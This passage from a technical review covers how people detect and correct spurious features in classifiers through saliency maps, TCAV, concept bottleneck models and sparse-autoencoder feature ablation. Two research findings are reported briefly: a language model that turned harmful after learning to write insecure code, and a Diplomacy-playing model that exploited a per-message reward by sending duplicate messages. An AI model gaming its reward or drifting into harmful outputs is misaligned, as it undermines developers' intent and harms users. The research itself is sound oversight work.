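In a follow-up, workers crossed out words they thought shouldn't count, and the retrained classifiers did better on the websites. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. When the algorithm chose the posts, they removed about 200 words on average, and 174 of those words were each removed by at least half the workers.

Highlighting probably works better for text than for photographs, because a highlighted word is itself the feature. A highlighted patch of a photograph has a colour, a texture and a shape, and the person still has to guess which one matters.

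### Noticing the background without rejecting the model

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested saliency maps on a network that distinguished birds from dogs. In its training images, every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it was right on 97% of pictures that contained no animal.

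The maps reflected this. The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with two reference maps, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the first reference, which marked only the background, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the second, which weighted the background by what was highlighted when the animal was absent. A person who looked at the maps could therefore have seen that the background mattered.

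To find out whether people would act on such maps, the researchers recruited 54 participants to play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, participants saw pictures of dogs, along with the breeds the model predicted and the maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

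| Model | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants mostly judged the models by their predicted labels. They rejected models that had been trained on faulty labels or had scrambled weights because the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the saliency maps.

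The model that relied on the background was a partial exception. With every kind of map, most participants said the map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected. But their ratings of this model varied more than their ratings of the other faulty models, and some people still recommended it. Many participants seem to have noticed a problem but not considered it enough to reject the model.

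Adebayo and colleagues note that participants may have relied on the labels because they could recognise the breeds, and might behave differently on an unfamiliar task. An overseer choosing between two heads on training images couldn't rely on the labels, since both heads give the same ones there. The study suggests that overseers have little practice in using saliency maps, but it doesn't show that they would ignore the maps when the labels can't help.

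### Tags, stripes and blur

A tester might think to check for a familiar problem like a bird against the sky. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody knows what to look for. The three tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming a dog's breed. In each task, they added one of three spurious features to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

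The researchers then checked whether each network had learned the planted feature. They took images that the network didn't assign to the chosen class, added the feature, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of predictions switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every planted feature.

They compared maps in several ways, using the same measure of visual similarity as before. As a rule of thumb, they count 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives results for plain gradient maps.

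| Comparison | Tag, hand X-rays | Tag, dogs | Blur, hand X-rays | Blur, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known feature: spurious model's map against a map of the planted feature alone | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Unknown feature: spurious model's map against normal model's map, on images without the feature | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| False alarm: normal model's map against spurious model's map, on images with the feature | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
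| False alarm: normal model's map against a map of the planted feature alone | 0.56 | 0.76 | – | – |

The first row shows that the maps marked a tag in the picture reasonably well but marked blur poorly. Blur scored low with all four map methods tested and on all three tasks.

The second row represents a tester who has only ordinary images. A high score here is bad, because it means the two models' maps look alike. The scores for gradient maps are fairly low, so the maps differed. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that such maps don't reveal the tag. That seems reasonable, because a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, and a somewhat different pattern of dots on a hand doesn't suggest a tag.

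The false alarms matter most for choosing between heads. On dogs, the gradient map resembled a map of the tag alone slightly more when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). The tag's sharp edges and high contrast may be enough to make it show up on the map in either case. An overseer comparing the two maps could easily conclude that both models used the tag, or pick the wrong one.

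Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly split the participants into two groups and told only one about possible spurious features. As in the 2020 study, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Each participant saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

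| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Again going by medians, people who hadn't been told what to look for didn't clearly reject the spurious models with any of the explanations. Those who had been told did so only with concept scores, where the median was 2.

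The explanations still helped somewhat. People who hadn't been told gave the spurious models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with a SmoothGrad map, a difference the researchers report as statistically significant. With the map, the same group gave normal models a median of 4. Someone who rated a normal head 4 and a spurious one 3 would choose correctly between them side by side, even though neither rating is a rejection. The medians don't show how many individuals ranked the models that way.

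Willingness to recommend a model is also a poor measure of whether someone has recognised a feature. A participant may notice the tag and decide it does no harm, or may reject the model for an unrelated reason. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The rating scale may also be too coarse. Participants who had been told about spurious features but saw no explanations gave the spurious models a higher median rating than the normal ones.

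Some newer work has the same limitation. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a 2026 paper on making gradient maps clearer, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether maps gave enough information and made the model's answer trustworthy. High ratings would show that the students liked the maps, but nobody had to identify the feature the model used.

### Information that people can't see

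In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that saliency maps contain more information than the earlier 2022 study suggested. They first criticised its measures, using a toy test that compared ideal maps, which highlighted exactly the right thing, with maps of random noise. The ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965 on the measure for known features, and the noise scored slightly higher on the other two measures. Such similarity scores are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

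Their alternative is to train a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious model or a normal one. The score is this classifier's accuracy, where 50% is chance. For each planted feature, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the second classifier on the maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the maps from the other 30.

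On flat shapes, accuracy ranged from 72% to 83% depending on the planted feature. On three-dimensional shapes, it was at least 98.7% for all three features, and it stayed above 98% for images from unrelated classes that didn't contain the planted feature. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used.

They tested no people, so their result doesn't contradict the user study. The second classifier had also learned from many maps of models with the same planted feature. An overseer has no such collection, and nobody could assemble one for an unforeseen feature. The result supports automatic checks more than it supports asking people. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes a similar move away from human inspection. According to the paper, early methods sorted maps into groups for a person to examine, while more recent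 ones automatically compare a model's maps with those of a second model trained to predict the spurious feature.

### Predicting and checking a model's answers

If people understand which features a network uses, they should be able to predict its answers. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background. Participants predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they studied 12 similar photographs along with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for these 12 examples. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced the maps by dividing the network's score backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel had a share.

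Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). Both groups would have done better by always predicting that the network would report the animal, which it did in 10 of the 14 photographs (71%), although participants couldn't have known that. They did especially badly when the network was wrong, predicting 46.9% of its false reports and 36.7% of the animals it missed. One reason may be that maps for missed animals highlight very little, since a map can only mark evidence that is present.

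The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of the features they listed were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline. Without maps, only 54.6% were, and participants more often mentioned general properties such as colour and background. This helps if the network relies on legs, but if it relies on lighting, the maps could draw attention away from that, a risk that Alqaraawi and colleagues point out.

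In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay participants to check a network's answers instead of predicting them. Participants saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Most also saw one kind of visual aid. Some photographs contained tiny alterations designed to fool the network.

| Visual aid | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
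|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small part of an image that gives the label the highest score. The map of the most prominent object came from a separate program with no access to the network, so it contained no information about how the network reached its answer. People still did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that maps often just highlight the main object, whether the network is right or wrong.

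Maps looked more useful when the researchers considered only unaltered photographs of everyday things and weighted them by how often each kind occurs. People were then correct up to 88.8% of the time with maps and 84.8% with confidence scores alone. But the map that did not depend on the network was among those that helped, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the network.

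Experts didn't do better with maps. Five machine-learning researchers who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and six who used similar photographs averaged 76.7%. These groups are very small, but the result matches that for lay users on everyday objects. Checking a label also differs from identifying a feature, because someone who knows birds can reject a wrong label without knowing why the network chose it.

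Researchers often score saliency maps by how well they overlap with a box drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues found that these scores correlated only weakly with how well people did (between −0.12 and 0.22). A good overlap score is therefore weak evidence that an overseer could use the map.

### Features in the same place

Better maps or more user training might reduce some of these difficulties, but even a perfectly accurate map of locations can't distinguish two features that occupy the same location.

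The Grad-CAM formula shows why. Suppose a network has learned from red squares and blue circles, and it has one feature map for redness and another for square corners. A red square at the top right puts a 2 in the top-right cell of both feature maps and 0 everywhere else. A head that uses only colour has weights 1 and 0, and a head that uses only shape has weights 0 and 1. Both heads produce the same Grad-CAM map, with a 2 at the top right and 0 elsewhere. The sum over k adds the weighted feature maps together, so the finished map does not record which feature map each part came from.

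Finer maps might help a little, since they could highlight the edges for a head that uses shape and the interior for a head that uses colour, but the overseer would still have to know how to interpret that difference. Blur, contrast and lighting are even harder to recognise from a map because they are properties of a whole region or picture. The concept display in the experiment by Sixt and colleagues, which highlighted regions of each animal, had the same problem.

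Whether two features occupy the same part of an image depends on the data. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, a 2025 paper, maps the regions that contribute to a model's use of a spurious feature. In photographs of faces, where the spurious feature was gender, the maps for models that relied on it strongly highlighted the lower face. As the researchers weakened the correlation in the training data, the highlights moved towards the hair. An overseer might well notice such a shift. In chest X-rays, the highlighted regions were much more spread out, so a doctor would have less to recognise.

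A more direct way to test whether people can read a map is to hide what it is meant to explain. *Disentangling Hallucinations*, a 2026 paper about maps for models that respond to text prompts, does this with 200 participants from 21 countries. Each picture contains at least two different objects, and participants have to identify the one the map explains without seeing the prompt. This tests recognition rather than trust, but the objects are normally in different places, which makes them easier to tell apart. A harder test would use prompts for the colour and the shape of a single object.

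Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend showing the map with a measure of how much the network's answer depends on a property people can name, such as stripes for a zebra. The map would show the overseer where the network found its evidence, and the named property would show what kind of evidence it was.

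## Asking about concepts inside the model

Alqaraawi and colleagues wanted to show people a map together with a named property, such as stripes. To do that, a system has to find the property inside the network, which holds thousands of numbers for each picture, none of them labelled "stripes". A person can define the property with example pictures, or designers can train the network to report concepts by name. An algorithm can also search a trained network for features, which a person then has to identify.

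Once a concept has a name, the system can ask whether it is present ("Is there water in this picture?") or whether it should matter ("Should water count?"). Anyone can check the answer to the first question by looking at the picture, but the second is a feature query, and only the overseer knows the answer. Much of the research on concepts tests the first kind of question. The system can use the answer to correct a prediction, but not to learn which rule the overseer meant.

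### Testing for a concept that a person defines

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. It works on a finished network without retraining it:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
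2. Run both sets through the network and record the numbers in one layer, called activations.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how much the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

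In symbols, the sensitivity of class k to the concept for picture x is

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations, h_k is the score that the rest of the network computes from them, and v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1. A gradient map uses the same kind of calculation, but for single pixels instead of a direction that stands for stripes. The TCAV score is the share of the class with a positive sensitivity:

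TCAV = (number of pictures in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of pictures in class k)

Suppose five waterbird pictures have sensitivities to water of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and −0.3. Four of the five are positive, so the score is 0.8. Sensitivities ten times as large would give the same score, because only the signs count. If a new set of random pictures turned the vector slightly and changed the 0.02 to −0.01, the score would drop to 0.6. *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes the sometimes large variance of TCAV scores to this all-or-nothing counting.

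Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and discard a concept unless its scores consistently differ from 0.5.

This test can't detect a poorly defined concept, because the vector also picks up whatever else the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. An overseer who defined "water" with photographs of ducks on lakes would similarly get a vector that partly stands for ducks. Pictures of lakes without ducks would work better, but the overseer would first have to suspect that water was the problem.

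Kim and colleagues checked TCAV scores against a known answer by training networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each. The word named the object in some versions of the data and was often wrong in others. They then tested each network on photographs without words to see how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely tracked the networks' accuracy on this test.

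The researchers also tested people on the same networks, using saliency maps instead of TCAV. Fifty online workers looked at the maps and rated how important the picture and the printed word were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. There is little evidence from users on TCAV. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, though, concept scores were the only aid with which forewarned participants clearly rejected spurious models.

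### Correcting a concept by hand

A concept bottleneck model reports named concepts as part of its normal work. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. One part of the model, g, turns the image into a list of concepts. The other part, f, sees only that list and predicts the label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Designers need concept labels for the training images. In return, a person can change an entry in the list and see the prediction change.

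Here is a small invented model for telling waterbirds from landbirds. Its second part computes

z = 3 × (webbed feet) + 3 × (water in background) − 2

and gives "waterbird" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Shown a duck in a forest with its feet half hidden by leaves, the model puts the probability of webbed feet at 0.2 and of water at 0. So z = 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, and the probability of "waterbird" is 20%. The overseer looks at the picture, sees a webbed foot and changes 0.2 to 1. Now z = 3 − 2 = 1, and the probability is 73%. If the overseer had missed the foot and entered 0, it would have fallen to 12%.

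The correction fixes this picture but does not change the rule. For a woodpecker beside a lake, the model correctly predicts no webbed feet and plenty of water, so z is again 1 and the model classifies the bird as a waterbird. The overseer has no concept to correct, because the mistake is in the weight of 3 on water. Setting that weight to zero lowers the woodpecker's probability to 12% and leaves the duck's at 73%, but the system would learn to make that change only from a feature query.

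Koh and colleagues tested corrections on knee X-rays and bird photographs. The X-ray model predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and then graded arthritis from 0 to 3. Correcting two concepts reduced its typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird model classified birds into 200 species using 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wing is black. Corrections also improved its accuracy, but it took several to make a large difference.

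The corrections came from the dataset, so nobody tested whether a person would make them accurately. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic for this reason, and because they gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. Even the true concept values slightly increased the error in one version of the X-ray model, whose training had put too little weight on the concepts relative to the final grade. This was probably because the model's "bone spur" number no longer stood for bone spurs alone.

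A bottleneck can also reduce reliance on the background before anyone makes a correction. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of scene for training, then swapped the scenes for testing. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the best bottleneck models. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the background less useful for predicting them. But all 112 concepts describe birds, so whoever chose them had already decided that the model should use the bird rather than the scenery.

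### Choosing which concept to ask about

With 112 concepts, an overseer can't check every one for every picture. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways to choose. The simplest picks the concept the model is least sure about, measured by entropy. Another estimates how much the final prediction would change:

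s_i = (1 − ĉ_i) D(ŷ_0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i D(ŷ_1 ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ_i is the model's probability that concept i is present, ŷ is the current prediction, and ŷ_0 and ŷ_1 are the predictions after the answers "no" and "yes". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

For the duck in the forest, suppose the model also reports whether the belly is white but makes no use of it:

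| Concept | Model's probability | Weight in the final step | Uncertainty | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webbed feet | 20% | 3 | 0.72 bits | 0.15 |
| White belly | 50% | 0 | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| Water in background | 0% | 3 | 0 bits | 0 |

Choosing by uncertainty would lead to an unhelpful question about the belly, while choosing by expected change would select the feet. Neither method would select the water, because the model correctly detects, with high confidence, that there is none. These scores identify concepts the model may have detected incorrectly, so they can't show that it is using a concept the overseer never intended.

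Uncertainty was still a good way to choose which concepts to correct. On the bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 concepts to halve the error when they chose at random, but only 12 when they chose by uncertainty. The advantage was smaller when one question covered a group of related concepts, such as all the possible wing colours. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups when chosen at random and 7 when chosen by uncertainty.

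Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined uncertainty with influence and cost:

score_i = α × uncertainty_i + β × influence_i − γ × cost_i

They tuned the weights α, β and γ on held-out data. For chest X-rays, they consulted medical experts and set the labeling effort at 1 for very easy concepts, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. Influence is the difference between the predicted label's current probability and its average probability after the possible answers. For the duck's feet, it is only about 4 percentage points, because a "yes" would raise the probability of "waterbird" a lot, a "no" would lower it, and the two changes partly cancel. Shin and colleagues' formula avoids this by averaging the sizes of the changes.

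Chauhan and colleagues found that five questions per image were enough for a clear gain. They report a gain of 5–10% over competing methods in the abstract, and 20–25% in the results section over methods that always ask in the same order. They took the answers from dataset labels and ran no experiments with people.

One of their illustrations, a photograph of a bird with closed wings, suggests why that matters. Their method queried the shape of the wings and the colour under the tail, which was in shadow. The model was uncertain because it couldn't detect them, but a person might not see them either. The answers could still come from the dataset, because its labels recorded what was typical of the species.

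### Right labels from the wrong concepts

A model can confuse concepts and still get every label right. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light will always stop when it should, so an overseer can't reveal the confusion by providing more "stop" and "go" labels. If someone later adds a rule that lets the car ignore red lights in an emergency, the car could fail to stop for pedestrians.

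BEARS looks for such confusions by training several concept readers, one after another, to get the labels right while disagreeing about the concepts. Reader t maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ KL(p_t ‖ average of p_1 to p_t) + γ₂ H(p_t)

p_t is the reader's set of concept probabilities. The middle term rewards it for differing from the average, and the last rewards it for being uncertain. This is close in spirit to DivDis, except that the disagreement is about concepts, so the readers can disagree even on pictures where they all predict the same label.

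Suppose one reader labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light", another labels both "pedestrian", and both label green lights correctly. Their averaged prediction has an entropy of 0 bits for green lights and 1 bit for each of the other two, where it is split evenly between the two labels. The system therefore asks what the object in the road is, which most people could answer at a glance.

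Marconato and colleagues tested this on patterns of coloured shapes, starting from a model that had seen concept labels for ten red squares. After 50 queries chosen by BEARS, concept accuracy was above 90%. With random queries, it levelled off at about 75%. Choosing queries where a single ordinary model had low confidence did no better, because that model had high confidence even when it was wrong. On a related task with handwritten digits, ordinary models got at least 90% of the labels right but only about 43% of the concepts.

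The correct answers to those queries are already recorded, and Marconato and colleagues used these answers instead of asking annotators. The method also needs a fixed list of concepts and a known rule connecting them to the labels, and an overseer whose data don't distinguish ducks from lakes usually has neither.

### What people answer when asked about concepts

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) recruited 89 participants online and asked each to describe two bird photographs using all 28 groups of concepts, for a total of 4,984 answers. Participants selected the options they thought plausible, such as "orange" and "red" for a wing, then dragged bars to show how likely each was. The concept models had got about half of the photographs wrong.

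Most participants' probabilities were reasonably accurate on average, but partly because they correctly gave zero to rare options such as purple. A few participants were very inaccurate. Participants tended to put small probabilities too low and large ones too high, and 0 and 100 were the most common answers. Collins and colleagues think many people saved effort by ignoring less likely options and rounding up the likely ones. Participants also seldom chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even when it was the right colour.

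The researchers checked answers against the typical features of each species, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of unusual birds. They also checked the answers by hand and found real mistakes. But they don't report an overall error rate for the answers, which would be hard to define when someone answers "70% dagger-shaped, 30% pointed".

When given to concept models, some of the answers corrected a wrong identification and others made a right one wrong. Models trained with uncertain labels did better, but the problem remained. In simulations, too much uncertainty in training also hurt performance.

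Even a simple "probably" is hard for a model to use. The original bird dataset let annotators mark an answer as a guess, probable or definite, and Collins and colleagues found that the number they substituted for "probably" could change accuracy dramatically. Suppose the overseer says the feet of the duck in the forest are "probably" webbed. If the system treats that as 90%, the probability of "waterbird" is 67%. If it uses 60%, the probability is 45% and the model still classifies the duck as a landbird.

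Shin and colleagues describe a worse but common way to handle doubt, which is to record a concept as absent if the annotator can't see it. A black wing that is hidden in the picture, for example, is recorded as not black. When they applied this practice to pictures for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the error rose to more than seven times its original level.

An accurate answer can also cause errors. Designers often clean up the bird data by giving each species its most common features, so the model learns that a black tern has black underparts. Some black terns have white underparts, and if the overseer correctly reports this, the model may change a correct identification to a wrong one.

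*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports that people struggle to identify the concepts in an image when the list is too long, and that they prefer explanations with fewer than 32. The 112 bird concepts are far above that number, though the 28 groups are below it. A shorter list is easier to answer about but may leave out something the model needs. When Shin and colleagues hid half the concepts in simulations, the error was still about 13% after they had corrected all the others.

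### Asking people to reject features found in a network

Asking about a prepared list of concepts helps only if the spurious feature is on it. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) instead looked for the units near the end of an image classifier that contributed most to each class. Online workers then saw the photographs that most activated a unit, with the active region highlighted, and judged whether the feature was core or spurious for that class. Fingers, for example, were one spurious feature for the class "band aid".

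These workers judged whether features were relevant, which few of the studies so far had asked people to do. But Singla and Feizi had defined a core feature for them as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious feature as one that only tends to appear with it. The workers therefore applied these definitions and didn't report an intention of their own. Under them, water is spurious for a waterbird, even if the overseer is the ecologist who wants to sort photographs by habitat.

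Highlighting a wing doesn't distinguish its shape from its colour, so a worker may also label a feature "core" without knowing which of the two the unit responds to.

More recent methods remove the features that people reject. Many of them use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations x as a much longer list

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

in which nearly all the entries are zero. Training chooses W and b so that another simple calculation can recover x from z. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers hope that each stands for something a person can recognise.

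Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used this in a method called SHIFT. Their training data were short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier could rely on profession or on gender. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the biographies, using a language model's activations.
2. Estimate how much each sparse feature affects the classifier's output and keep the most influential ones.
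3. Read passages in which each of these features is active, and mark the ones that have nothing to do with the profession.
4. Set the marked features to zero whenever the classifier runs.

Setting the marked features to zero raised the accuracy of a classifier built on a small language model from about 62% to 88% on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in both professions. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 24% to 76%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased biographies, with the marked features still at zero, raised overall accuracy to 93%, about the same as training on balanced data.

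This result matters because the biographies contained no disambiguating examples and nobody had to supply any. The person answered feature queries instead of label queries. But the researchers themselves marked the features, knowing that gender was the planted one, and a feature that responds to "she" and "her" is easy to name and reject. They didn't test an overseer who didn't know what to look for.

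Concept ablation fine-tuning applies the same idea during training. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, looked for unwanted directions in a language model's activations, using sparse autoencoders or a statistical summary of how training had changed the activations. They read examples of text for each direction, picked out the unwanted ones, and then trained the model again while removing them:

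h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the list of activations and v is an unwanted direction of length 1. Since the model can't use that direction during training, it has to learn the task another way. Afterwards it can run normally, with nothing removed.

One test used a language model that began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after it learned to write insecure code. Removing the directions that the researchers had marked cut the harmful answers to about a tenth, and the model still learned the coding task. Again the researchers judged which directions to remove, and these choices were probably easier than most because few people would want a coding assistant to draw on ideas of violence or crime.

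Removal works cleanly only if the direction is accurate. Suppose the first number in h measures the bird and the second measures the water. If v = (0, 1), the activations (2, 3) become (2, 0), which removes the water and leaves the bird. But if someone defined "water" using pictures of ducks on lakes, v might be (0.6, 0.8). Removal would then change the activations for a duck in a forest from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), cutting the bird signal by more than a third and adding a false signal for water.

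### When the examples suggest the wrong name

Someone who marks a feature as irrelevant usually decides what it is by looking at the examples that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can mislead. When they took the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, a language model, from one collection of text, the sentences often had an obvious pattern, but sentences from another collection suggested a different pattern for the same neuron. Each collection contains only a narrow range of the sentences people might write, so what its top examples have in common may reflect the collection more than the neuron.

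The fully matched Waterbirds data could mislead an overseer in the same way. If a unit responds to webbed feet, the photographs that activate it most will all show ducks or gulls on water, and the overseer could easily name the unit "water". More generally, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* reports that the choice of pictures used to produce an explanation greatly affects the result.

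The examples that activate a feature most strongly may also be unusual. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that seemed to respond to pale staining in images of tissue but could be most active on empty slides, which are pale but show no tissue. The researchers had AI models name features from example images and then use each name to predict where the feature would be active on new images. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure on which guessing would get 50%. For tissue images, names based on the most extreme examples scored 63.6%, and names based on a broader range scored up to 69.9%. Satellite images showed a similar difference. On computer-generated faces, which contain fewer oddities, highly activating examples worked better.

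No people took part in that experiment. *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (Widmer, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) compared names from people with names from a program. Each name was a list of up to seven concepts meant to describe what one set of photographs had and another lacked. In direct comparisons, 296 online workers preferred the human list 87% of the time. The program relied on Wikipedia categories, and newer AI models would probably come closer to the human lists. The human lists also had an advantage because each combined three people's suggestions.

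Even a name that sounds right may be of little use. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a language model learning to play the strategy game Diplomacy. They ran its transcripts through a different language model and used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more or less common during training. They grouped related features into hypotheses, such as that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona. For comparison, they had another AI model read summaries of the games and suggest hypotheses directly.

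Three developers of the game environment rated 54 hypotheses yes or no. They found 90% of the hypotheses from summaries worth exploring, compared with 85% from grouped features and 63% from single features. In a separate study, 32 people saw pairs of short excerpts and tried to tell which excerpt came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to help them.

| Source of hypothesis | Hypotheses tested | Improved people's accuracy |
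|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 12 | 7 |
| Summaries | 6 | 1 |

The type of hypothesis that experts rated highest was therefore less useful here. Some hypotheses from grouped features helped a great deal, including one about the imperial persona, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. Another, about diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered it by 28 points, and several of its excerpts contained no foreign language. The individual figures are rough because each hypothesis had about 15 responses, and 7 out of 12 is close to chance. Yan and colleagues also note that hypotheses from summaries describe long-term strategy, which is hard to see in a short excerpt.

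### Naming a feature and judging it

A correct name doesn't guarantee a correct judgement, and a wrong name doesn't always do harm. Suppose the overseer means the bird:

| What the feature responds to | Overseer's name for it | Overseer's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | "Water" | Remove | The model stops using the background |
| Water | "Water" | Keep, because ducks live on water | The spurious feature stays |
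| Water | "Blue" | Remove | The model stops using the background |
| Webbed feet | "Water" | Remove | The model loses an intended feature |

The overseer in the second row has understood the model correctly. Ducks do live on water, but the overseer also needs to realize that a rule based on water will fail on a duck in a forest. Better example images wouldn't help with this, but a question about a duck in a forest might. The overseer in the last row knows exactly what they want and still damages the model.

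As with Clarify, researchers can't tell the first row from the third by the model's final accuracy, or the first from the second by a name alone. They would have to record the name, the decision and the overseer's intention separately.

Yan and colleagues found a feature that became active when the player sent duplicate messages. It was easy to name, and a simple text search confirmed the name, but judging it took more thought. The designers had given the player a small reward for each message, so the reward encouraged duplicates, though the designers presumably didn't want them. The player also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

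Kim and colleagues give one example of an expert who understood a concept score and objected to it. They applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease and showed the results to a doctor. For mild disease, the network gave weight to a type of aneurysm that normally indicates a more severe grade, and it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance in mild cases. She could judge the feature because doctors already have criteria that link each sign to a grade.

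## Asking people in words which features matter

The doctor who objected to the eye-disease network could have told it how to treat that type of aneurysm before it was trained. This suggests a simpler kind of feature query that uses only words, without example images, maps or concept scores.

The overseer has to understand the question and know the answer, which some people work out only when asked. They don't have to think of the feature themselves, which some users of Clarify found hard.

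### Judging words in documents

Asking people which features matter is easiest to try with text, because the features are words and so already have names. In one collection of news stories, "storm" appears in 50% of those about Hurricane Mitch and 75% of those about Hurricane George, so it does little to tell the two groups apart. "Mitch" appears in 42% of the stories about Mitch and none of those about George. Anyone can see that "Mitch" is the more useful word, but a classifier can't learn this from two labelled stories.

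The example comes from Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), who tested how well people make such judgements in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*. Six graduate students and two employees of an IT company took part, with two or three people on each of five sorting tasks. For each task, the researchers used the labels of the whole collection to rank words and short phrases by how much each reveals about a document's topic. They mixed the top 20 with terms from much lower in the ranking and showed them one at a time. Participants marked each term "relevant" or "not relevant/don't know".

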